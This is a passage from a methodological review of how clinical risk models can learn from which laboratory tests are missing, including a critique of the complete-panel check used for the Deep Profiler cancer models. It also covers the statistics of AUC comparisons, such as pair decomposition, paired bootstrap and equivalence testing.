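The theorem assumes that the same measured values always produce the same imputed value, so it does not cover methods that draw the imputed value at random. One common method of this kind, predictive mean matching, copies a real result from a patient with a similar predicted value. Sharafoddini and colleagues used it and assumed that a model cannot distinguish imputed values from real ones. That assumption is much more reasonable for copied results than for values from a fixed formula.

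A model can sometimes infer from a patient's other results that a test is missing, even if the software fills the gap with an ideal random draw. If the software drew the missing albumin value from the results of otherwise identical patients, the albumin column would add no information about the gap to what the other columns already provide, but those columns can provide a lot. In the Geisinger records, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues could often predict which common tests a patient had from that patient's other results.

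### Autoencoders and reconstruction loss

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its inputs into a short list of numbers, called a code, and then tries to reconstruct the inputs from that code. Developers use it to fill gaps, or they pass the code to a classifier that predicts the outcome. Since there is no true albumin value to compare with the reconstruction, they often compute the error only on the measured inputs:

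reconstruction loss = Σ Rⱼ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² / Σ Rⱼ

Here xⱼ is the value of marker j, x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction, and Rⱼ is 1 if the laboratory measured the marker and 0 if not. For the patient without albumin, any reconstructed albumin value gives the same loss.

This prevents the network from learning to reproduce the placeholder, but the placeholder still enters through the albumin input and affects the code. The loss doesn't penalize a code that differs between patients with and without the test. Distinguishing these patients may even help with reconstruction, because a real albumin result is useful for reconstructing calcium and a placeholder is not.

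If the developers train the autoencoder and the classifier together, they add a second loss for errors in predicting the outcome. Training then favours any feature of the code that improves the prediction, including traces of the missingness pattern. The same issue arises with the Deep Profiler network in the next section. If the developers train the autoencoder first, the outcome loss doesn't affect the code, but the classifier can still use any traces the code contains.

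Yi and colleagues found evidence of such traces in AutoRec, an autoencoder that recommends films and computes its loss only on the ratings a user has given. When they hid random selections of one user's ratings, the predicted ratings changed with how many ratings remained, even though users' actual average ratings hardly depended on how many films they had rated.

An autoencoder that fills in only the missing values has the same weakness as regression. Unless it adds random noise, each albumin value it fills in is a fixed function of the other inputs, so these values lie on a surface, usually a curved one.

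### Sequence models and the comparison at Duke

Some sequence models receive a list of events, each with a test name, a value and a time. The patient's list has entries for haemoglobin and calcium but none for albumin. The model can use the names on the list to infer which tests are missing, and the list's length to estimate how many tests she had. Other sequence models, like the LSTM in Los Angeles, divide time into equal steps and need a value for each marker at every step, so developers fill in the gaps as they would in a table.

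*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of handling missing laboratory results at Duke University Hospital. The study used data from 105,198 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would die or move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. Of the 12 laboratory tests, five were missing about half the time and seven about 90% of the time. Doctors had ordered a lactate test at some point for 40% of the patients who deteriorated and 14% of the others.

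The researchers tried five strategies:

- the mean of the measured results
- the middle of the normal range
- random values that depend on the patient's other results (conditional imputation)
- four categories for each test: low, normal, high and unknown
- a missingness embedding, in which a neural network learns a short list of numbers to represent a missing result

They also tested versions of the first four that carried forward the patient's last result when there was one. As a benchmark, they trained models on age, sex and race alone.

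| Type of model | Benchmark AUC without laboratory data | Best strategy with laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.640 | Last result, otherwise a normal value |
| Simple neural network | 0.715 | Last result, otherwise a normal value |
| LSTM | 0.732 | Embedding or categories |

All three types of model generally improved on their benchmark when they received laboratory data. Conditional imputation was the worst of the five strategies for all three, although it produces the most realistic values. The best strategies at Duke either explicitly marked a result as missing or assumed it was normal. Sim and colleagues found a similar pattern on South Korean wards, where filling in realistic values worked less well than filling in normal ones.

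This suggests that information about which patients were untested improved the models' predictions, but the benchmark cannot show by how much. The improvement over 0.732, for example, combines the effects of the test results and of the pattern of missing tests. Separating them would require at least an order-only model, which Sun and colleagues did not include. They also reported each strategy's AUC only in a graph, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

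### Language models

A language model receives the record as text. Developers usually list only the tests that have results, so the text for a patient without an albumin result would not mention albumin. A model that has learned from medical writing which tests hospitals usually run could in principle detect the omission. Developers can instead add a line saying that albumin was not measured, which serves as a missingness indicator in words.

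*Mind the data gap* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, December 2025) compared the two formats in ten language models, using records from Columbia University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV. Without task-specific training, the models estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital, staying longer than seven days or returning within 30 days. The researchers also tested each format with an added instruction to consider why tests might be missing and how that should affect the answer.

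In one example, the text for a 42-year-old patient stated that lactate, blood gases and INR, a test of blood clotting, had not been measured. From this, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, inferred that doctors had not suspected severe sepsis, that the patient was probably breathing normally and that there was no sign of treatment with blood thinners. It estimated a 30% chance of a long stay, but its estimates for this patient ranged only from 30% to 35% across the formats, so the reasoning made little difference to the prediction.

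Across all patients, the effects were inconsistent. Kobayashi and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurred. For GPT-OSS 20B, every way of drawing attention to missing tests improved predictions of long stays but worsened predictions of death. For Qwen 3 14B, another open model, calibration error rose by more than 50% when the prompt included the instruction.

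The researchers conclude that larger models tend to benefit and smaller ones can do worse. The evidence is weak, because no estimated effect of model size was statistically significant at either hospital. The newest of the ten models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Which tests were missing was clearly informative, even though the language models' results were mixed. A logistic regression trained on the same MIMIC-IV patients did better with missingness indicators than without them. Seven of its ten largest weights for predicting long stays were on these indicators, as were eight of the ten for predicting death. The individual weights are hard to interpret because tests from the same panel are usually missing together.

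### What remains without an indicator column

An evaluator may try to make a model blind to the pattern by deleting the indicator columns and training it again. This removes the most obvious source of information, but others may remain:

| How the software handles missing albumin | What can still reveal the gap |
|---|---|
| The same constant for everyone | The repeated value |
| A branch in a decision tree | The blank itself |
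| A separate model for each pattern | The choice of model |
| A regression or autoencoder fill | An exact relationship with the other markers |
| A random draw | Other results that predict which tests doctors order |
| A list or text of results | The absence of an albumin entry |

Deleting a single indicator removes even less information, because doctors order many tests together. In Sharafoddini and colleagues' data, the indicators for bilirubin and three liver enzymes had pairwise correlations of at least 0.95. The invented patient has no liver enzyme results either, so those gaps would largely reveal that albumin is missing too.

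Changing the indicator without retraining causes a different problem, because it can give the model an impossible test result. In the linear model described earlier, suppose the evaluator changes this patient's indicator from 1 to 0 but leaves the placeholder of 0 in the albumin column. The model then processes the 0 as a measured albumin of 0 g/L. Her score rises by 2.2, which in a logistic regression multiplies her odds of the outcome by about nine. That increase reflects the impossible albumin value, so it is a poor measure of how much the model relied on the test being missing.

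A more direct check is to train a second model to predict whether each patient's albumin was missing, using exactly the inputs that the original model receives after missing values are filled in. An AUC close to 1 on new patients means that those inputs can still be used to identify who was missing albumin. An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring only if the second model is at least as flexible as the original. Neither result shows whether the original model uses this information. Testing that requires changing which values are missing and measuring how the model's predictions change.

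## The complete-panel check in a cancer-risk study

Singh and colleagues ran the complete-panel check on three models that estimate a person's risk of colorectal, liver or lung cancer from routine blood tests. They posted the study as a preprint in October 2024 and published it in *Scientific Reports* in April 2025. The details below come from the preprint. All nine researchers worked for Siemens companies at the time. They hoped doctors could use the scores to decide whom to encourage to have a diagnostic test or join a screening programme.

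### Patients, visits and the 18-marker rule

The records came from a US healthcare provider and combined laboratory results with insurance claims. The researchers used billing codes to find people who had undergone a procedure that can reveal one of the cancers, such as a colonoscopy, an abdominal ultrasound or a chest X-ray. To confirm a cancer, they required a diagnosis code and at least one further code for cancer diagnosis or treatment.

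For patients with cancer, the study used blood tests from the 12 months before the procedure. For everyone else, it used any visit that had later records. All patients were aged 40 to 89 and had no earlier cancer.

Some visits had a single marker and others had every marker in the complete blood count and the comprehensive metabolic panel. Singh and colleagues discarded all visits with fewer than 18 markers, accepting the loss of data to keep the model from overfitting to which markers a visit included. This rule removes the crudest form of the missing-measurement shortcut, in which the model uses the fact that a visit has only one or two tests.

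Tests can still be missing under this rule. The researchers calculated some markers from others, such as the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine, or the percentage of each type of white cell from its count. If these calculated values count towards the 18, a detailed blood count could reach the minimum without a metabolic panel.

Fixing the list of tests in advance can also limit missing results. In *Using artificial intelligence in a primary care setting to identify patients at risk of cancer*, Soerensen and Christensen used a predefined profile of 25 blood tests that general practitioners could order for patients with vague symptoms. The doctors still decided who needed the profile, but they did not choose among the 25 tests.

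Singh and colleagues also added several groups of patients to their data:

- people without cancer who had not been screened during the study period
- people with chronic kidney or liver disease and no cancer
- newly diagnosed cancer patients with no screening code on record, whom they added only to the data for developing the models

The researchers split the patients two to one into development and validation sets before adding the third group. They also removed visits for severe infections such as sepsis.

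These additions matter because doctors test different groups for different reasons. For example, doctors monitoring patients with chronic liver disease usually order albumin and liver enzyme tests. Adding these patients to the cancer-free group could make a missing albumin result look like a sign of cancer, even if suspicion of cancer didn't affect which tests doctors ordered. A model could learn that link from the development data and then fail in a clinic with a different mix of patients.

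### How Deep Profiler handles the gaps

The three models use a neural network called Deep Profiler, which joins an autoencoder to a classifier that estimates the risk of cancer from the autoencoder's code. The autoencoder is of the variational type, which produces a probability distribution for each number in the code. Patients with similar markers then tend to get similar codes. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

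total loss = reconstruction loss + regularisation loss + classification loss

The reconstruction loss covers only the measured markers. The regularisation loss keeps the distributions in the code close to a standard shape, and the classification loss penalises wrong predictions of cancer. Because training combines these losses, the code can keep information about which markers are missing that helps predict cancer, as described in the previous section.

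The first Deep Profiler paper, *A deep learning approach for predicting severity of COVID-19 patients* (Singh, Kamaleswaran and colleagues, 2021), gives more detail on missing values. Singh and colleagues used records from hospitals in the United States and Spain. They warned that patients with mild symptoms may have fewer tests and that a model could learn this pattern. To guard against this, they filled each gap with the marker's median. They also hid some of the measured values at random during training so that the network would learn to handle many different gaps.

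Hiding results at random weakens the link between missing results and the outcome but does not remove it. Suppose albumin is missing for 40% of patients with cancer and 10% of the others. A model that uses only whether albumin is missing has an AUC of 0.65. If the software then hides 30% of the remaining albumin results at random, albumin is missing for 58% of patients with cancer and 37% of the others, and the AUC is still about 0.61.

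As another precaution, the cancer study trained ten models for each cancer on different parts of the data and averaged their scores. Averaging helps reduce errors that differ between models. But if a missing albumin result is associated with cancer throughout the development data, the association will appear in nearly every large subset, and all ten models can learn the same shortcut.

### The models' accuracy and the steps of the check

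| Cancer | AUC | Patients with that cancer in the validation set | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 0.76 | 94 | ±0.06 |
| Liver | 0.85 | 189 | ±0.03 |
| Lung | 0.78 | 224 | ±0.04 |

The margins of error come from a standard approximation that uses the first two columns of figures and assumes many more patients without cancer than with it.

Singh and colleagues used likelihood ratios for the check. To interpret a patient's score, they found patients in the development set with similar scores and divided the odds of cancer in that group by the odds in the whole set. Repeating this across the range of scores gave a curve of likelihood ratios.

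The check has four steps:

1. Rank the model's inputs by importance and take the top 15.
2. Keep only the patients who have at least nine of those 15.
3. Redraw the likelihood-ratio curve for these patients.
4. Compare it with the curve for all patients.

Singh and colleagues concluded from this comparison that the models "did not learn patterns related to missing marker measurements". The check is easy to run because it needs no new training or data, and it examines the models that doctors would use. How far it supports the conclusion depends on which measurements are still missing in the subgroup, how the evaluator calculates the curves and how many patients the curves are based on.

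### Which gaps remain in the subgroup

The check does not hold the missingness pattern constant, because up to six of the 15 leading inputs can still be missing. One of the 15 is age, which is known for every patient, so the rule requires at least eight of the other 14. Those 14 inputs could be present or missing in 16,384 combinations, of which 6,476 satisfy the rule and only one is a complete panel. Far fewer combinations will occur in practice.

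The limit of six is awkward for these blood tests because the comprehensive metabolic panel has exactly six markers that the basic panel lacks: albumin, total protein, bilirubin and three liver enzymes. A patient with a blood count and only a basic panel could remain in the subgroup even if all six were among the top 15. The invented 61-year-old woman in the previous section, who had no albumin result, is such a patient.

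A model could rely entirely on this gap and still pass the check. Suppose it gives a high score to everyone with only a basic panel and a low score to everyone with a comprehensive one. If all these patients have at least nine of the top 15 inputs, the check removes nobody, so the two curves are identical.

A table of the patterns left in the subgroup would show whether this is a concern. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) includes a chart of this kind for 707 patients at a hospital in North Carolina. The index combines ten measurements, including albumin, cholesterol and blood pressure, to estimate the strain that long-term stress puts on the body. Ten measurements allow 1,024 patterns, but only 16 occurred, so they all fit in one chart. A second chart shows how many patients lack each combination of measurements.

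The rule covers only the top 15 inputs, but the absence of lower-ranked markers may still reveal which panel a doctor ordered. An evaluator could instead require one marker from each panel that doctors order separately.

### An earlier check with every marker present

The COVID-19 study included a stricter check. Singh and colleagues re-evaluated Deep Profiler on the patients who had all ten inputs to the study's smaller model (age and nine laboratory markers), of whom there were only 300. Accuracy rose slightly for the more severely ill patients and fell for the least ill.

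With 300 patients spread over five levels of severity, small changes in either direction could easily be due to chance. The researchers gave more weight to a two-dimensional map of the patients' codes, where the 300 were spread evenly among the other patients. They took this as a sign that the model was not grouping patients by how many values were missing. The map can reveal a separate cluster, but it compresses each patient's code from eight numbers to two. A small shift in the code could change a patient's score without producing a visible cluster.

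They had also compared the number of missing inputs across the levels of severity. Nearly half of the patients lacked at least half of the 57 inputs the larger model could use, but the number missing was distributed similarly at every level, so it was not a strong predictor on its own.

However, the total can hide differences between individual tests. The study reports how many patients in the training data had each result, which gives these percentages for D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, and C-reactive protein:

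| Worst outcome in hospital | Patients | D-dimer on file | C-reactive protein on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No respiratory problem | 1,792 | 34% | 18% |
| Mild respiratory problem | 3,357 | 44% | 27% |
| Moderate to severe respiratory problem | 526 | 67% | 40% |
| Severe respiratory problem with organ damage | 328 | 55% | 42% |
| Death within 30 days, or transfer to a hospice | 1,023 | 46% | 21% |

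Patients with moderate to severe breathing problems were about twice as likely to have each test as patients with none. Some of this gap may be because hospitals had different testing habits and mixes of patients. Either way, which tests were missing gave information about severity that the number of missing tests did not.

In the cancer study, Singh and colleagues cite the COVID-19 work as evidence that Deep Profiler is robust to missing markers, but that work gives mixed support. When the COVID-19 researchers tested the smaller model on patients from Mount Sinai in New York, its AUC for predicting death fell from 0.85 to 0.74. They attributed the fall to two white-cell percentages that were missing for every patient there. Since all these patients had the same gaps, the fall is not evidence of a shortcut. But if the researchers are right about the cause, the model is less accurate when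 important markers are missing.

Yilmaz, Sezer and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance and generalization of an AI algorithm with real-world clinical data*, later tested the same algorithm on 638 COVID-19 patients at a hospital in Ankara, where almost no laboratory results were missing. All of the patients had a C-reactive protein result, compared with 26% in the original training data, and at least 600 had each of the other eight laboratory markers.

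The concordance index, which extends the AUC to outcomes with more than two levels, was 0.80 in Ankara and 0.71 in the original test data. The algorithm can therefore rank patients well when missing tests provide almost no information. But the Ankara patients were sicker. There, 47% had at least a moderate to severe respiratory problem or died, compared with 24% in the development data. This difference in case mix could have raised or lowered the index, so the comparison cannot show how much the model had relied on which tests were missing at the original hospitals.

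Neither result applies directly to the cancer models. They have the same general architecture, but the researchers trained them on different patients, whose missing tests were related to the outcome in different ways.

### How a shortcut changes the likelihood-ratio curve

When measured with a likelihood-ratio curve, a model that relies on missing tests can do better among patients with near-complete panels, although an evaluator might expect it to do worse. Suppose the odds of cancer are 1 to 40 among all patients but 1 to 60 in this subgroup, because patients with missing tests are more likely to have cancer.

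The first case is a model that uses the missingness pattern and accounts for it correctly. A score that corresponds to odds of 1 to 10 among all patients then corresponds to the same odds among those with near-complete panels. The likelihood ratio for that score is 4 among all patients, because 1 to 10 is four times their baseline odds of 1 to 40. In the subgroup it is 6, because the baseline odds there are 1 to 60. The curve therefore rises even though the model uses the missingness pattern.

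Suppose a model ignores which tests are missing, and missingness is unrelated to its score once cancer status is known. A score with a likelihood ratio of 4 among all patients will then have the same ratio in the subgroup, where the odds of cancer at that score are 4 to 60, or 1 to 15.

So the evaluator should hope to see matching curves, and a higher curve in the subgroup can be a warning sign. The comparison works only if the evaluator recalculates the starting odds for the subgroup. If the odds stay at 1 to 40 in the formula, the first model has a ratio of 4 in both groups and appears to pass, while the second model's ratio falls from 4 to about 2.7 and it appears to fail.

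| | Ratio among all patients | Ratio in the subgroup, using its own starting odds | Ratio in the subgroup, using everyone's starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the gaps | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Model that ignores the gaps | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |

Real models fall between these two cases, and the subgroup may differ from the other patients in ways that also change the curve. Evaluators should therefore report each group's starting odds alongside the curves.

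### What the shaded ribbons measure

The shaded ribbons around the likelihood-ratio curves in the cancer study show how much the ten models in the ensemble differ from one another. They do not include how much the curves might change with a different group of patients, which is the main uncertainty when comparing a subgroup with the whole.

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) includes an ovarian cancer example in which the researchers set aside 100 patients as a fixed test set. They then repeatedly drew a new training sample of 400 patients, filled in its missing values, trained a model and applied it to the same 100 people. The spread in each person's estimated risk shows how much the prediction depends on the training sample. It cannot show how accurate the models would be on another 100 people, because the test patients never change.

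The uncertainty from the test patients can be large even if all ten models agree. Suppose ten of the 40 people with colorectal cancer in a subgroup (25%) have a high score, compared with 5% of a very large group without cancer. The likelihood ratio of a high score is then 5. But the 95% confidence interval for ten out of 40 is about 14% to 40%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 8. If the ten models gave nearly identical scores, the ribbon would be narrow despite this uncertainty.

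The text of the cancer study does not give the number of patients in the subgroup. The full validation set had only 94 patients with colorectal cancer, so the subgroup had at most 94 such patients. The evaluator could estimate the sampling error by repeatedly resampling the patients with replacement and recalculating both curves each time. Each resample should keep all of a patient's visits together, because repeated blood tests from the same person are not independent. The spread of the difference between the two curves would then show how large a change the check could have missed.

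### The signal in missing albumin

A supplementary table in the cancer study lists how many patients had each marker. The albumin figures show that, at least for colorectal cancer, the data contained a signal that a model could have used:

| Group | Patients | With an albumin result | Albumin missing | AUC of "albumin missing" alone | Likelihood ratio of "albumin missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
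| No cancer | 17,390 | 16,329 | 6.1% | – | – |
| Colorectal cancer | 387 | 239 | 38.2% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| Liver cancer | 751 | 631 | 16.0% | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| Lung cancer | 752 | 704 | 6.4% | 0.50 | 1.0 |

Singh and colleagues did not report the percentages, AUCs or likelihood ratios, which follow from their counts by simple arithmetic. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of patients with cancer who have the feature − share of patients without cancer who have it)

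For colorectal cancer, this gives 0.5 + (0.382 − 0.061) / 2, or about 0.66. The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of patients with the disease whom a test flags against the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. A yes-or-no predictor gives only one point between the two ends of the curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the usual rule of joining the points with straight lines, and the formula gives the area under those lines. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives the same answer.

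The patients with colorectal cancer were about six times as likely to have no albumin result as the patients without cancer. This may seem surprising, because doctors often skip a test when they expect a normal result. The table doesn't show the reason. Some of the patients with cancer may have had only a basic metabolic panel, perhaps before a procedure. Another possible reason is that the researchers added cancer-free people with chronic liver or kidney disease, who probably have albumin tests more often than most people.

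The figures are limited as evidence about the models because they pool the development and validation patients. The AUCs therefore don't describe the validation set on which the researchers measured accuracy. For colorectal cancer, the table's 387 patients match the two sets combined. The table has fewer patients than the combined sets for liver cancer (751 compared with 815) and lung cancer (752 compared with 907).

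The newly diagnosed patients added to the development set could also account for much of the colorectal signal. The validation set had 94 colorectal cases, so a two-to-one split would put about 188 in the development set. It had 293, so roughly 105 were probably extra patients. If all of them lacked an albumin result, so did 43 of the other 282 colorectal cases across both sets, or about 15%. The AUC for distinguishing those 282 from the patients without cancer would then be about 0.55. On this rough estimate, the extra patients could explain most of the signal but not all.

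Even so, the models learned from the whole development set, including the extra patients. If missing albumin was predictive mostly because of those patients, a model could have learned to use it but gained little from it in validation. If it was equally predictive in both sets, using it could also have raised the reported AUC of 0.76.

Albumin is also only one marker. Knowing whether it was missing was almost useless for predicting lung cancer (AUC 0.50), but knowing which other tests were missing might still have helped. An order-only model covering every marker might predict any of the three cancers better than albumin's missingness alone.

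To find out whether Deep Profiler used any of this information, an evaluator would need both the models and the individual patients' records. Singh and colleagues offer the code for running the models on request, but they licensed the records from a data company, Prognos Health, so other researchers would have to get access from the company.

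## What a stable or falling AUC shows

An evaluator can run the complete-panel check with the AUC instead of likelihood-ratio curves. Patients with complete panels all have the same missingness pattern, so an AUC clearly above 0.5 in this group must come from the measured values and other inputs such as age. A model given only age and sex is a useful baseline for judging how much the blood tests contribute.

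The AUC among patients with complete panels does not measure how the model scores patients with missing results. If a developer changed the model to give a 99% risk to every patient without an albumin result and left all other scores alone, this AUC would stay the same. Only the AUC for all patients could change, and it also depends on how the model ranks patients with different patterns of missing results against each other.

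### Splitting the AUC by pattern

The AUC compares a random patient with the disease (a case) with a random patient without it (a non-case). Let pⱼ be the share of cases with pattern j, and qₖ the share of non-cases with pattern k. The two choices are independent, so the chance of drawing a case with pattern j and a non-case with pattern k is pⱼ × qₖ. If AUCⱼₖ is the probability that the model ranks such a pair correctly, adding up all the possible pairs of patterns gives

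AUC = Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ × qₖ × AUCⱼₖ

AUCⱼₖ is a within-pattern AUC when j and k are the same and a cross-pattern AUC when they differ. The overall AUC depends on both kinds, so it is not an average of the AUCs within the patterns, as Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume warned.

The formula works for any way of dividing patients into groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019) derived it in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* to study whether risk scores treat groups such as men and women equally. In one example, they used logistic regression to predict coronary heart disease within ten years for 4,658 people in the Framingham study. The model's AUC was 0.768 both among men and among women, but comparing patients across the sexes revealed a difference that these AUCs did not show. The model ranked a man who developed the disease above a woman who did not with probability 0.795, and a woman who developed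 it above a man who did not with probability 0.737.

A model can also have a high overall AUC but do no better than chance within one group. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives an example with six people in two groups, where the overall AUC is 0.89 but the AUC within one of the groups is 0.5.

For the complete-panel check, let w be the share of pairs in which both patients have complete panels. The formula then becomes

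AUC for all patients − AUC for complete panels = (1 − w) × (average AUC of the other pairs − AUC for complete panels)

Restricting the evaluation to patients with complete panels lowers the AUC if the model ranks the excluded pairs of patients better, on average, than the remaining pairs, and raises it if the model ranks them worse. An unchanged AUC means only that the two averages are about the same. The model may still rank some excluded pairs well because of the missingness pattern and others badly because it lacks important values.

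### Example A: the check reveals the shortcut

The next two examples are invented. In both, 62% of cases and 94% of non-cases have complete panels, which is close to the shares of colorectal cancer patients and cancer-free patients with an albumin result in the study by Singh and colleagues. Everybody else is missing the same tests, to keep the arithmetic short.

In example A, the model has an AUC of 0.70 both among patients with complete panels and among patients with missing results. It also adds a fixed amount to the score of every patient with missing results. Because the amount is the same for all of them, it doesn't change their ranking among themselves, but it changes how they rank against patients with complete panels.

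A formula in Kallus and Zhou's paper shows by how much. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the average scores of the cases and the non-cases, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a distance of 0.74. Suppose the bonus is 1.41 standard deviations. Cases with missing results then score 2.15 above non-cases with complete panels, which gives an AUC of 0.94. Cases with complete panels score 0.67 below non-cases with missing results, which gives an AUC of 0.32.

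| Case's panel | Non-case's panel | Share of pairs | AUC | Share × AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 58.3% | 0.70 | 0.408 |
| Incomplete | Complete | 35.7% | 0.94 | 0.336 |
| Complete | Incomplete | 3.7% | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Incomplete | Incomplete | 2.3% | 0.70 | 0.016 |
| All | All | 100% | | 0.772 |

The overall AUC is 0.77. The bonus makes the model much worse at ranking complete cases above incomplete non-cases, but under 4% of pairs are of this kind. It makes the model much better at ranking incomplete cases above complete non-cases, which account for more than a third of pairs.

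Here the AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.70 in the complete-panel check, and the model's overall AUC without the bonus would also be 0.70. The drop is therefore a good estimate of how much the shortcut added.

### Example B: the shortcut hides a loss of accuracy

In practice, losing some test results often makes patients harder to rank, although example A assumes it does not. In example B, the model has an AUC of 0.77 among patients with complete panels but 0.60 among those with missing results, because the missing tests were useful. The model also adds a smaller bonus of 0.83 standard deviations for missing results.

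| Case's panel | Non-case's panel | Share of pairs | AUC with the bonus | AUC without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 58.3% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Incomplete | Complete | 35.7% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Complete | Incomplete | 3.7% | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Incomplete | Incomplete | 2.3% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All | All | 100% | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The overall AUC is again 0.77, the same as for complete panels, so the evaluator would conclude that accuracy had not fallen. But the bonus raised the overall AUC by about 0.06, almost as much as in example A. Without it, the model would have been poor at recognising cases with missing results. The bonus offset the effect of the missing values almost exactly, so neither effect was visible in the comparison.

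If the model in example B had no bonus, the same check would show the AUC rising from 0.71 overall to 0.77 for complete panels. When the missing tests are useful, an evaluator should expect this kind of rise from a model that ignores which tests are missing. An unchanged AUC can then be a reason to suspect that the model relies on that pattern. Deep Profiler's result does not rule out a similar cancellation, although it came from likelihood-ratio curves.

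A drop isn't conclusive either, because the AUC can also fall when cases and non-cases with complete panels are harder to tell apart, as the next section explains.

### How much of the difference could be chance

Both AUCs are estimates from a limited number of patients. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC:

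SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Here θ is the AUC, n₁ is the number of cases and n₀ is the number of non-cases. Q₁ is the probability that two random cases both score higher than one random non-case. Q₂ is the probability that one random case scores higher than two random non-cases. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by

Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

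The validation set for colorectal cancer had 94 cases. If 62% of them had complete panels, the check would use 58 cases. For an AUC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. With 5,000 non-cases, the standard error is 0.039, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±0.08, which is as large as the drop in example A. With an interval of 0.62 to 0.78 for complete panels, an evaluator could not tell whether the AUC differed from 0.77.

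Adding non-cases would hardly help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 58 cases. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many cases.

The approximation is reasonably dependable. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method, which uses the individual scores, on forty data sets from drug discovery. The two methods gave very similar standard errors, and differed most on the two data sets with the fewest positive examples, eight and sixteen. Evaluators should therefore be careful with missingness patterns that contain only a handful of cases.

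How small a margin of error needs to be depends on the question. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute lung failure, used the same formula to plan for about 41 cases and an expected AUC of 0.75. The researchers judged the resulting interval, from 0.66 to 0.84, narrow enough to show whether their marker was useful, but it would be too wide to detect a change of 0.07.

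### Why overlapping groups need a paired comparison

The margin of ±0.08 applies to a single AUC, but the check compares two, so it requires a margin for their difference. The patients with complete panels are also part of the full group, so chance affects both AUCs in similar ways. If the 58 cases happen to be easy to recognise, both AUCs will be too high. Treating the two groups as separate ignores this overlap and usually exaggerates the uncertainty in the difference.

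*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) covers a related case, in which two diagnostic methods score the same patients. Its method reduces the standard error of the difference between the AUCs to account for their correlation. The complete-panel check compares one model's AUCs in two overlapping groups, so an evaluator will usually find a paired bootstrap easier. This uses the resampling described earlier for likelihood-ratio curves, with both AUCs recalculated in each resample.

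The interval spans the middle 95% of the differences between the two AUCs. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) uses the same principle to compare two models that rate interactions with AI systems. It resamples whole interactions 10,000 times, so all the ratings of an interaction stay together.

A paired comparison can be much more precise. In example A, with 94 cases, a very large number of non-cases and bell-shaped scores, the margin for the difference is about ±0.08 if the evaluator wrongly treats the groups as separate, but about ±0.04 with a paired comparison. The paired interval for the drop of 0.07 is about 0.03 to 0.11, which excludes zero.

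More resamples cannot make up for too few cases. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* used 50,000 paired resamples to compare models on several accuracy measures, but the test set had only 50 patients, 12 of them with malignant tumours. The researchers acknowledged that a 95% interval for the share of malignant tumours detected would span about 38 percentage points.

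### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

If the interval for the difference includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant. The AUC may still have changed, because the interval may also include differences that matter. Hanley and McNeil pointed out that a small study can easily miss a real difference. They calculated that a study comparing AUCs of 0.70 and 0.775 in separate groups would need 286 cases and 286 non-cases in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

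A stricter rule for completeness makes the model more likely to pass the complete-panel check, because fewer patients remain and a significant difference becomes less likely. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with repeated experiments. If researchers count two non-significant results as a successful replication, they can nearly always get one by making the samples small enough.

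In an equivalence test, the evaluator must show that any change is too small to matter. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends calculating a 95% interval for the difference and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a version with two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and the other to rule out a fall larger than the margin. At the usual 5% level, this is equivalent to using a 90% interval, so it is slightly less strict.

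The result depends largely on the margin. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that too wide a margin makes a claim of equivalence meaningless, and too narrow a margin makes equivalence hard to establish. Researchers generally have to fix the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to pass.

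*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses a strict margin and gives reasons for it. The researchers chose an AUC difference of 0.005 before comparing their models, and considered any smaller difference unimportant in practice. The margin was also about a tenth of the effect they were studying, and about as large as the variation they saw when they repeated the training with different random starting points.

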